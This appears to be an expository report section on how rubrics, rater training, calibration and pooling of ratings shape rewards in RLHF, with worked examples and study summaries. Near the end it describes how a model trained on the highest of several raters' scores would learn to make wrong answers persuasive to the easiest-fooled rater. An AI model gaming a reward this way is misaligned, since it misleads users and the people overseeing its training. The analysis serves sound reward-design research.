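Many rubrics describe the solution that their writer would have given. Suppose a question asks for a proof that switching doors wins the Monty Hall game two times in three. The contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3. The textbook proof uses Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities. A rubric based on that route might give one point for each of these:

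- stating the host's rules
- writing down the chance that the host opens door 3 for each position of the car
- getting those chances right
- combining them with Bayes' theorem
- concluding that switching wins two times in three

A proof by cases, which checks whether switching wins for each position of the car, is also correct, but it gets only 2 points, for the rules and the conclusion.

A different rubric could give a proof one point each for stating the rules, covering every position of the car, taking only steps that follow logically, drawing the conclusion those steps support, and reaching the right answer. The proof by cases gets all 5 points.

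The table also includes a wrong answer that follows the textbook route. This answer assumes that the host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, although he is equally likely to open door 2. Bayes' theorem then gives one half, the popular wrong answer.

| Answer | Points for the expected route | Points for sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof | 5 | 5 |
| Textbook route with one wrong number, concludes one half | 3 | 3 |
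| Proof by cases | 2 | 5 |

The route rubric gives the wrong answer a higher score (0.6) than the correct proof by cases (0.4). The other correct proof scores 1.0. If these three answers form a training group, their average reward is 0.67. The proof by cases is furthest below that average, so training discourages it more than the wrong answer. With the other rubric, training encourages both correct proofs and discourages only the wrong answer.

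A rubric that scores only the final answer also treats the two proofs equally, but would give full marks to a lucky guess. Asking whether each step follows avoids this problem, though the judge then has to understand the argument instead of comparing it with a model solution.

### AI graders and unexpected solutions

AI graders sometimes mark down a correct solution because it differs from the one they were given. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an AI grader sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave a lower mark when the approach differed significantly. On the quality of solutions, the AI grader agreed with graduate teaching assistants 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. Much of that gap had other causes, since the AI grader was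 also harsher about small errors and required every step to be spelled out.

A developer who removes the model solution to protect unusual proofs will also reward more wrong ones, because the model solution helps the grader notice errors in well-written proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested an AI grader without a model solution or marking scheme. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points out of 7, it gave 1.7 points too many on average. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, a sophisticated presentation had hidden a fundamental logical error.

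Developers can keep the reference solution and tell the grader how to treat alternatives. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to prove theorems, instructs its grader to match the steps of a valid alternative to rubric items that play the same logical role. In the Monty Hall proof, listing the three cases would earn the points for the calculation with Bayes' theorem. *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter. It does not allow an alternative step to contradict key facts in the reference solution, and it gives no credit for an incomplete alternative, even one whose central idea is right.

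Another option is to grade each solution twice and keep the higher score. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) did this with a fixed rubric and a flexible one that allowed uncommon but valid approaches. The results matched teaching assistants' marks better than either rubric alone. But if either score is too high, this method keeps the error. If each rubric wrongly passes 10% of bad solutions, and the mistakes are independent, keeping the higher score passes 19%.

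Partial credit is harder to make fair. Under the grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a complete and correct proof gets all 7 points whatever its method, but partial progress generally gets a point only if the grading guidelines mention that particular step. A half-finished unconventional proof can therefore score 0 when an equally promising conventional one would score 1. A model rewarded by such a grader during training might learn to avoid a new approach that it seldom completes at first.

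### Which mistakes a rubric corrects

A rubric should help most with answers whose wording is unfamiliar or hedged. Criteria about content give the judge no reason to deduct points for a bare table or a cautious tone, though AI judges may do so anyway. In the study of college mathematics, AI graders sometimes penalized an unusual presentation even after recognizing that the solution was valid, and the researchers had to add instructions not to. A rubric also helps with answers that take long to check, because it divides one big judgement into smaller ones, but it can't help a judge who doesn't understand the individual steps.

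An argument that uses evidence from another field will score poorly if the rubric lists the evidence its writer expected. For example, a rubric for the Monty Hall problem is unlikely to include a point for evidence about pigeons. A broader criterion, such as "supports the conclusion with sound evidence", would let the argument earn credit, but only if the judge can assess the claim about pigeons.

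A rubric written by someone with a false belief makes that error permanent, just as a wrong stored answer does. If the participants in Granberg and Brown's experiment wrote rubrics, graders using most of those rubrics would award the point for the wrong conclusion.

Checking a rubric takes much less expert time than checking the labels it replaces. If three experts each spend an hour on a rubric that will score 1,000 answers, that is about 11 seconds of expert time per answer. They could also try the rubric on several correct solutions that use different methods, and rewrite any criterion that one of those solutions fails. Before training starts, this would catch many rubrics that require a particular method, but it would not catch a false belief that all three experts share.

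### Should originality earn points?

If raters undervalue unusual answers, adding points for originality may not fix the problem. A model in training will tend toward the easiest way to earn those points, and strange wording is easier to produce than a new idea. An AI judge may not distinguish the two, like the one that usually rated scrambled stories as more creative.

For most questions, removing the penalty for an unexpected method is better than adding a bonus for it. Suppose a developer adds 2 points for originality to the 5 for sound steps. A flawed but original answer that earns 3 points for its steps then gets 5 out of 7, the same as a perfect textbook proof. The developer could break the tie by awarding the originality points only to correct answers, but the model would still learn to prefer an unusual correct proof to a conventional one, even for a student who would learn more from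 the textbook version.

Research proposals are different because the user wants something new, but the criterion should still require the novelty to serve a purpose. Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, advises grant applicants to explain how an innovation will address a specific gap and move the field forward. A rubric could similarly award the point for novelty only when a new method does something the usual one can't, such as solving a case it leaves open.

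## Would training and calibrating raters help?

Even a good rubric depends on whoever applies it. A developer who can't find enough experts could train the existing raters or correct their scores statistically afterwards. Both are forms of calibration, which means bringing raters' scales into line. Journals and funding agencies have tried both, with modest results.

### Training reviewers

The largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned 609 *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. Reviewers judged one test paper before the training, a second two to three months after it, and a third about six months later. Each paper was a published study to which the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors.

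| | Self-study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review quality, second paper (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Major errors found, second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Recommended rejection, second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |

The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of less than 0.4 in review quality would be too small to matter to editors, and both gains fell below that. By the third paper, the difference in errors found was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. But the self-study group still recommended rejection more often than the untrained group (91% versus 74%).

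All three papers deserved rejection, so the trained reviewers' verdicts were more often correct. But the trial included no sound papers, so a reviewer who had only become harsher would have done just as well. The lasting rise in rejections looks a little like harshness, although some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject a paper. If training makes preference raters harsher towards anything that looks wrong, it will lower the ratings of unconventional correct answers.

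*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two trials at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rated the usefulness of reviews on a five-point scale. In the first, reviewers with poor ratings received brief feedback from editors. Their ratings fell by 0.13 points, while those of similar reviewers without feedback rose by 0.16. In the second, average reviewers received fuller feedback, including an example of an excellent review, and their ratings rose by 0.06 points, compared with 0.12 without feedback. All these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

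The journal then tried mentoring. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, followed 46 new reviewers, 24 of whom could discuss their first three reviews with one of the journal's best reviewers. The mentored group's reviews averaged 3.5 for quality, compared with 3.4 for the others. With so few people, the trial could have missed a gain of half a point.

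Reviewers were poor judges of whether training had worked. *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers* (Callaham and Schriger, 2002) reports on two workshops. Everyone at the first, which lasted four hours, expected to write better reviews afterwards. At the second, 73% of participants improved on a test at the end. Neither group's later reviews were rated higher than those of similar reviewers who had not attended.

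Bruce and colleagues pooled five comparisons of training with normal practice and found no effect on review quality. Their finding that training increases rejections comes from the *BMJ* trial alone. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a later Cochrane review of ten trials, concludes that training may bring little or no improvement and that most of the evidence warrants little confidence.

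### Agreement on what a score means

The most favourable result is that training increased agreement between raters. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed some of their 75 public health professors an 11-minute video about NIH's nine-point scale for grant proposals. All the professors then scored four short descriptions of proposals, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. Those who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the rest.

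The descriptions came word for word from NIH's definitions of the scores, which the video had just explained. Nobody read a proposal, so the study shows that people can quickly learn what a 5 means, but not that they will agree on which proposals deserve one. Sattler and colleagues call it a best case. In real grant review, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found that reviewers who received reports on their own scoring agreed no better than those who received a general report, though the trial had only 41 reviewers.

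A developer who asks raters for scores from 1 to 100 could train them with a video like Sattler's. The video would help less with preference labels, which record only which answer the rater preferred.

Boudreau suspects that training fails because the hard part of reviewing is predicting the value of new work, which no workshop can teach. Houry and colleagues instead blame feedback, because reviewers hear little about their reviews, and only long after they have finished thinking about them. Both explanations leave more hope for training preference raters. Many AI answers are either right or wrong, and a rater who makes dozens of comparisons a day could learn after each practice question whether the choice was correct. Nobody has tested whether such practice reduces the novelty discount.

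### Correcting for leniency

Statistical calibration leaves reviewers as they are and adjusts their scores. The usual model is

score = quality + the reviewer's leniency + noise

We can estimate leniency when reviewers have papers in common. In this invented example, two of three reviewers score each paper.

| Paper | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
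| 1 | 8 | 6 | | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 7 | | 5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

A scores 2 points above B on paper 1 and 2 points above C on paper 3, while B and C agree on paper 2. If the three reviewers' leniencies average zero, A's is +1.33 and B's and C's are each −0.67. Subtracting these from the scores shows that paper 3 scored higher than paper 2 only because A reviewed it. Real scores don't fit this exactly, so a program looks for the paper qualities and reviewer leniencies that minimize the total squared error. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) extends this method to other differences between reviewers' scales.

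Correcting scores for leniency can't add much if reviewers differ little in leniency. For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence estimated a score variance of 1.28 from what reviewers of a paper had in common, 0.24 from leniency and 1.27 from everything else. By these figures, removing leniency perfectly would raise a single reviewer's reliability only from 0.46 (1.28/2.79) to 0.50 (1.28/2.55).

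Nor can organizers remove it perfectly, because each reviewer scored only about four papers. Suppose someone scored four papers an average of 1 point above their true quality. Some of that is chance, and under the model the best estimate of the person's leniency is

0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/4) = 0.43

points. In practice nobody knows the true quality either, which makes the estimate worse.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) objects that reviewers' scales can differ in more complicated ways. One reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. Adding a constant to one reviewer's scores can't fix that. The paper quotes John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried correcting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

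Wang and Shah prove that the common response of ignoring scores and keeping only each reviewer's ranking wastes information, even if all we know is that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. Suppose a strict reviewer would give a bad paper 2 and a good one 3, while a lenient reviewer would give them 8 and 9. The two papers are randomly assigned, one to each reviewer. If the lenient reviewer gets the good paper, it scores higher by 7 points (9 to 2), but if the strict reviewer gets it, the bad paper scores higher by 5 points (8 to 3).

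Whenever one of the two assignments puts the scores in the wrong order, the other puts them in the right order with a larger gap. A rule that usually picks the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is large, is therefore right more often than a coin toss. With one of the suggested weightings, the rule picks the higher score 94% of the time when the gap is 7 (the right order) and 92% of the time when it is 5 (the wrong order), so it is right 51% of the time overall, which is a real but tiny advantage.

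### Why leniency cancels in a comparison

A preference rater judges both answers, so leniency has no effect on which one wins. If rater j scores answers A and B in private before choosing, the scores are

score of A = qA + bj + εAj

score of B = qB + bj + εBj

where q is quality, b is leniency and ε is noise. The rater picks A if the difference is positive:

difference = qA − qB + εAj − εBj

The leniency term b_j cancels when the same rater compares two answers. Apart from noise, even Wang and Shah's unevenly stretched scales don't change the choice, because each rater still gives the better answer the higher score. Correcting for leniency can therefore improve numerical ratings but not preference pairs.

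A novelty discount doesn't cancel if only B is unfamiliar. If the rater takes d points off B, the difference becomes

difference = qA − qB + d + εAj − εBj

If every rater takes the same discount d off strange answers, no analysis of their scores or choices can reveal it. A strange answer worth 7 with a discount of 1 gets the same scores as an ordinary answer worth 6, and the leniency model would estimate a quality of 6 for both.

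Raters' scores can show that some raters mark down strange answers more than others, but not how large the deduction should be. Suppose nine raters take a point off strange answers and a tenth takes off nothing. The tenth will look biased in favour of strange answers, and a program that brought everyone into line with the group would take a point off that rater's scores for those answers too.

Finding an error that raters share requires information beyond their scores. In *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, Lu and Kong (2023) ask reviewers to predict one another's scores as well as give their own. Their method uses the predictions to correct for superficial cues, such as the length of a proof. It assumes that reviewers know how such cues affect their colleagues.

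### Screening can remove the wrong raters

Companies that collect labels commonly mix in test questions with known answers and drop raters who miss too many. When they have no known answers, they can compare each rater with the majority or with the developer's own staff. OpenAI, for example, selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. Such screening can also remove people who know that the expected answer is wrong.

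In the earlier workforce, the 20% of raters who can check a strange correct answer choose it 95% of the time, and the others choose it 30% of the time. Suppose the first group is right on 95% of ordinary questions and the second on 85%. To stay, a rater must answer at least 16 of 20 screening questions correctly. The table compares three screening tests. In the second and third, 4 of the 20 questions have a strange correct answer.

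| Screening test | Non-checkers who pass | Checkers who pass | Checkers in the remaining workforce | Share of labels for a strange correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 20% | 43% |
| 20 ordinary questions | 83% | Nearly all | 23% | 45% |
| 4 strange ones, marked by majority vote | 72% | 51% | 15% | 40% |
| 4 strange ones, marked correctly | 35% | Nearly all | 42% | 57% |

The ordinary test hardly changes the workforce. When the test is scored against the majority's answers, it removes about half of the raters who can check. When the same 20 questions are scored against the correct answers, the strange answer gets more than half the labels, so adding raters would then help it, but the developer also loses about half the workforce.

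Continuous screening also changes how people answer. A rater who knows that switching wins two times in three still has a reason to choose "it makes no difference" if they will lose the job for disagreeing too often.

Peer review research offers some evidence that agreement is a poor measure of skill. Callaham found little correlation between how often reviewers' recommendations matched the journal's decisions and how well they detected flaws in a fictitious manuscript. Callaham did not examine unusual papers that deserved acceptance.

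### Does a rater agree with himself?

Developers can also compare each rater's answers with their earlier ones. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two public datasets. In one, PRISM, some people had unknowingly rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% of them the rater had no real opinion to report.

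In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. The paper's summary describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves contribute equally, dropping the less consistent half raises the average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

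The link between consistency and severity may partly come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely contradict himself by 15 points, even if he pays little attention. Ghafouri and colleagues had no correct harm ratings for comparison, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

Consistency tests detect raters who answer carelessly or have no settled view, but they can't detect an error that raters share. A rater who firmly believes that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem will say so every time, while one who works out the right answer between two tests will look unreliable.

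### Test questions whose right answers look wrong

A better test would include comparisons in which the correct answer looks wrong and the wrong one looks right. The Monty Hall problem fits this description, but many people have now memorized its answer. The earlier variant, in which the host opens a door at random and switching makes no difference, would catch raters who rely on memory.

Half of the strange answers in the test should be wrong. If they were all correct, a rater could pass by picking whatever looked odd, just as the *BMJ*'s reviewers could do well by rejecting everything.

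The results would separate a rater's ability from the discount. Suppose that being right is worth s points to a rater on the reward model's scale, and looking strange costs d points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing the strange answer are s − d when it is right and −s − d when it is wrong. Call these two numbers L₁ and L₂. Then

s = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

d = −(L₁ + L₂) / 2

A rater who chooses the strange answer 60% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong has L₁ = 0.41 and L₂ = −2.20. That gives an ability s of 1.30 and a discount d of 0.90. Training that worked would raise s. If it only made the rater more generous to strange answers, it would lower d and leave s unchanged.

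With forty questions, half of each kind, a developer could measure one rater's discount only to within about 0.9 points either way. That is too imprecise to decide whom to dismiss, but averaging over 100 raters would give a useful figure for the whole workforce. The developer could then compare the average discount before and after training, or between groups of raters with different backgrounds. The questions should cover several subjects, since someone who recognizes the right answer to a probability puzzle may still believe a myth about medicine.

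Psychologists already use questions of this type. In one question from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Among more than 3,000 people who took the three-question test, about a third got every question wrong and 17% got every question right. People's scores clearly differ, but nobody has shown that those who score well give better preference labels on strange but correct answers.

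As with rubrics, an expert who shares the popular mistake will put it in the answer key, so the developer should use only answers that someone can confirm by formal proof, calculation or simulation. That limits the test to subjects where such checks exist, and raters may apply a different discount to legal advice or a business plan.

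## Would combining the ratings differently help?

Raters will still disagree however well a developer trains and tests them, so the developer needs a pooling rule, which is a method for combining their judgements into a single reward. Grant agencies usually average reviewers' scores. In RLHF, the reward model pools all the raters' labels, and training the AI model on its scores can make unusual answers nearly disappear even if raters only slightly prefer conventional ones.

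### How training enlarges a small bias

A model trained only to raise its reward tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore also hold it near the model it started as, by maximizing

average reward − b × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and b is the strength of the hold. Ideal training reaches the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / b) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

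In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues combined this solution with the typicality bias they had measured in raters. If the reward is quality + α × log(starting probability), then

final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/b) × exp(quality / b)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Without the bias, α is 0, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers keep their original proportions. With the bias, the exponent is above 1 and the gap widens. Suppose the starting model gives a conventional answer 90% of the time and an equally good unusual one 10% of the time, and α/b is 1. Training then squares both probabilities, to 0.81 and 0.01, and the unusual answer ends up with 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2%.

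The value of 1 is only an illustration. The measured values of α (0.57 and 0.65) can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the log probability of the whole answer is 200 times the average per token, so using 0.57 would greatly exaggerate the bias.

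Starting from the raters' choices is safer. The measured bias led them to pick the less typical of two equally correct answers about 41% of the time. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give an unusual answer that it gave 10% of the time before training, if there were only one other possible answer.

| Raters who prefer the unusual answer | Strong hold (b = 1) | Medium hold (b = 0.5) | Weak hold (b = 0.1) |
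|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 7% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 87% |

With a weak hold, the model almost always gives the answer that most raters prefer, even if the majority is small. A remedy that raised the share of raters preferring the unusual answer from 41% to 60% would therefore change the model's answers far more than it changed the labels. With a strong hold, the model still rarely gives the unusual answer, even when most raters prefer it.

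In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace both problems to the training method, since they arise even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and nothing keeps the model near its starting point, the best-scoring model gives that answer every time. Keeping it near the starting model prevents this, but carries over whatever the starting model already favoured. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives a particular answer, and no ordinary reward can bring that answer back. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from a small model, it usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, a far more uneven split than 90 to 10, perhaps because longer texts are much less probable than short ones.

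Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%. The first version made one of the models write gibberish, so they restricted the matching to text that the starting model was reasonably likely to produce. That restriction could exclude some of the unconventional answers for which the bonus is most needed.

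Matching raters' preferences makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee, but less sense when one answer is right. If a model matched the participants in Granberg and Brown's Monty Hall experiment, it would recommend switching 13% of the time. That is better than never recommending it, but the model would still be wrong in 87% of replies.

Raters are not the only cause of the narrowing, because training on example answers can also reduce diversity. When Zhang and colleagues had one family of models write poems, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training, so more than half of the original diversity was lost before any preference label was used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a conflicting study by Liu, in which training on examples preserved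 diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may explain the conflict, since it finds that training on examples can narrow or widen a model's range of answers, depending on the model and the data. It also points out that collecting more preference data does not remove a bias towards typical text.

Liu tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that after preference training, a model's answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions. When a question has one correct answer, this narrowing does harm only if the model has settled on the misconception.

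### What a reward model learns from mixed raters

The enlargement starts from what the reward model has learned, which is limited when the model is fitted to a mixed group of raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways that aren't recorded in the reward model's input, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against all the other answers.

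This count doesn't reflect how much each rater has at stake. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot not to mention the grants. Most users gain a little convenience, but a few lose information that could decide whether they can afford college.

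Knowledge can get lost in the same way. Suppose a fifth of raters can check an answer and would give the correct one 10 points and its wrong rival 0. The others can't check and slightly prefer the wrong one, by 6 points to 5. The average scores are

correct answer: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0

wrong answer: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8

The correct answer wins on average score but gets only 20% of the preference labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

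Collecting scores instead of choices would keep this information, but it would also give raters with strong feelings more influence. If the same fifth of raters were convinced of a medical myth, the myth would score higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Choices also have a weakness, because under the Borda count raters can sometimes get the result they want by misreporting their preferences.

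Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, wide where raters seem to disagree and narrow where they don't. They tried it on a dataset in which some labels recorded which reply was more helpful and others which was more harmless, without telling the model which was which. One version explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when fitted to each kind of label separately, but only 53% when fitted to both, a drop that revealed that the labels followed conflicting standards.

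They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range instead of the middle. The usual reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% and rated helpfulness almost as well.

That is a sensible precaution against harmful replies, but it would put unconventional correct answers at a greater disadvantage. Suppose such an answer averages 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, because some raters see that it is right and others don't. A dull answer averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If scores are roughly normal, their first percentiles are 1.3 and 3.8, so the dull answer ranks much higher. A developer could still use the width of the range to find disputed answers and send them to experts.

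### Asking the model for several answers

After training has made unusual answers rare, users can recover some of them by changing the request. In the technique that *Verbalized Sampling* is named after, the user asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The most likely reply is then a varied list rather than the same joke every time. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%.

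In the poem experiment, this technique retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". A hundred ordinary requests produced 10% of the possible right answers on average, while the technique produced 67%. The share of correct replies fell from 100% to 96%.

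Most of that gain seems to come from asking for several answers at once, since a plain request for a list already produced 64% of the right answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities, did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the right answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 87.2%.

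*Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the technique mainly on diversity and on patterns the model had already learned. A question with fifty right answers is very different from the Monty Hall problem, which has one. Five replies to that problem might include "switch", but the user still has to choose, and someone who believes the odds are even will choose a reply that agrees. The technique also doesn't change the model, so anyone who asks without using it still gets the usual answer.

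Other fixes change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their state before the later training. This increased diversity even when combined with Verbalized Sampling. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep rare, high-quality answers in the training data or give extra weight to unique ones. These methods help an unconventional correct answer only if it scores well on the measure of quality, and a reward model with a novelty discount may score it too low to qualify.

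Verbalized Sampling may be more useful earlier, for generating the answers that raters will see. Raters can't prefer a correct answer that the model never produces, and asking for several answers shows them more unusual ones. There is some evidence that varied material improves training. Zhang and colleagues had two large models write 1,000 mathematics questions each and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three mathematics tests when the questions came from Verbalized Sampling, 34.3% with requests for lists, and 30.6% with ordinary requests.

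### Is disagreement a warning or a clue?

Pooling rules that protect unusual work mostly rely on how much raters disagree. They assume that a good unconventional idea has a few strong supporters, whose high ratings would be outweighed in an average.

The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes five studies, published in 2024, in which Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot found support for the first half of this assumption. Opinions of films at the Sundance festival varied more for novel films than for traditional ones, although the audience was largely critics, connoisseurs and people from the industry. The researchers also had participants rate the novelty of 1,088 business ideas from the television programme *Shark Tank*. Other participants then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel ideas, and disagreed more about the novel ones.

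Johnson and Proudfoot also found that people treat such disagreement as a sign of risk and withdraw their support. A novel idea can therefore lose support from the judges who dislike it and then from people who see that the judges disagreed. In Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024), Johnson says that disagreement reflects the evaluators more than the idea, since they may lack expertise or use different criteria. She recommends giving them all the same checklist, which would reduce the disagreement but could also lead everyone to apply the same wrong criterion.

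In the study of 49 journals, however, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. They counted reviews only as favourable or unfavourable, which could have hidden milder disagreements, and they measured novelty by the journals a paper cited, not by people's impressions. Both findings could be correct, but together they make disagreement an unreliable sign of novelty.

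Searching for disputed questions is probably least reliable for answers that contradict a settled belief. A developer using this method might have missed the Monty Hall problem, because most people agreed on the wrong choice.

Letting reviewers see one another's scores can also change their ratings. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports two experiments in real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators from seven universities and 97 projects. After evaluators scored a project, the researchers showed them scores from others, arranged to be higher or lower than their own. Evaluators were more likely to lower their score after seeing lower scores than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Lower scores also led them to look harder for weaknesses. Whether the other evaluators worked in similar fields made no measurable difference.

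When reviewers disagree about a project, this effect pulls the average rating down. If the project's supporters lower their scores by a point after discussion and its critics raise theirs by half a point, the average falls even though nobody has learned anything new about the project. Preference raters usually avoid this problem because they work alone. A developer who has them discuss their ratings should keep the labels they gave beforehand.

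Scientists don't seem to want agencies to ignore disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed 313 experienced biomedical researchers real project summaries with invented review scores and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, while raising the spread of scores by one standard deviation increased it by 1.8 percentage points. On a nine-point scale, the scientists would give up about 0.1 points of average score for one extra unit of variance.

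Two projects in the experiment both averaged 6.3, but one had a variance of 3.3 and the other 9.5. Ranking by average put both near the middle. Ranking by the scientists' preferences put the one with the higher variance ahead of 63% of projects and the other ahead of only 44%. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed. Scientists who worked close to a project's subject valued disagreement more, and applying their preferences changed about 10% of decisions.

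The experiment measured which projects scientists would choose, not which succeeded, so it can't show that disputed projects are better. Only about one in eleven invited scientists took part. Participants showed no extra preference for scores that split into two opposing camps, though this estimate was imprecise. We would expect that kind of split when a few raters can check an answer and the rest can't.

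### When one champion is enough

A stronger version of the same idea is to accept a project if one or two reviewers are enthusiastic, whatever the others think. Suppose five raters give an unconventional answer 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3, and all give a safe answer 5. The unconventional answer averages 4.6, so the safe one wins by 0.4 points. If only the two highest scores count, the unconventional answer wins 7 to 5. Carson's scientists would have almost no preference between the two, because the unconventional answer's variance of 3.84 is worth about 0.38 points to them.

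Counting only the highest scores also lets more wrong answers through. Suppose a developer has 1,000 strange answers, of which 100 are correct, and shows each to five raters. A rater champions an answer by declaring it right. One rater in five can check such answers and champions 95% of the correct ones. The other raters champion 5% of the correct answers, and all raters champion 5% of the wrong ones. The table shows the expected results.

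| Champions needed, out of five | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 8 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 89% |
| Two | 33 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 62% |
| One | 73 of 100 | 204 of 900 | 26% |

A majority rule accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects most of the correct ones. Accepting any answer that at least one rater champions lets through 73 of the correct answers, along with nearly three times as many wrong ones. If the wrong answers were more persuasive, so that each rater championed 20% of them instead of 5%, this one-champion rule would accept 605 of the 900 wrong answers.

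If the reward were the highest of five raters' scores, reinforcement learning would make wrong answers more persuasive. An answer that one gullible rater scores at 9 and the other four score at 2 would get a reward of 9, while an honest answer that all five score at 8 would get 8. Averaging the scores would favor the honest answer, 8 to 3.4. Training on the highest score therefore teaches the model to please whichever rater is easiest to fool. A scientist who submits a few proposals a year has little chance to learn what fools a reviewer, but a model in training produces a huge number of answers and receives a reward for each.

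Using a champion's support to decide which answers to check is safer than using it as a reward. In the example, if experts checked only the answers with at least one champion, they would check about 277 answers instead of 1,000 and still find 73 of the 100 correct ones. An answer would be rewarded only if it passed the check, so fooling one rater would not be enough.

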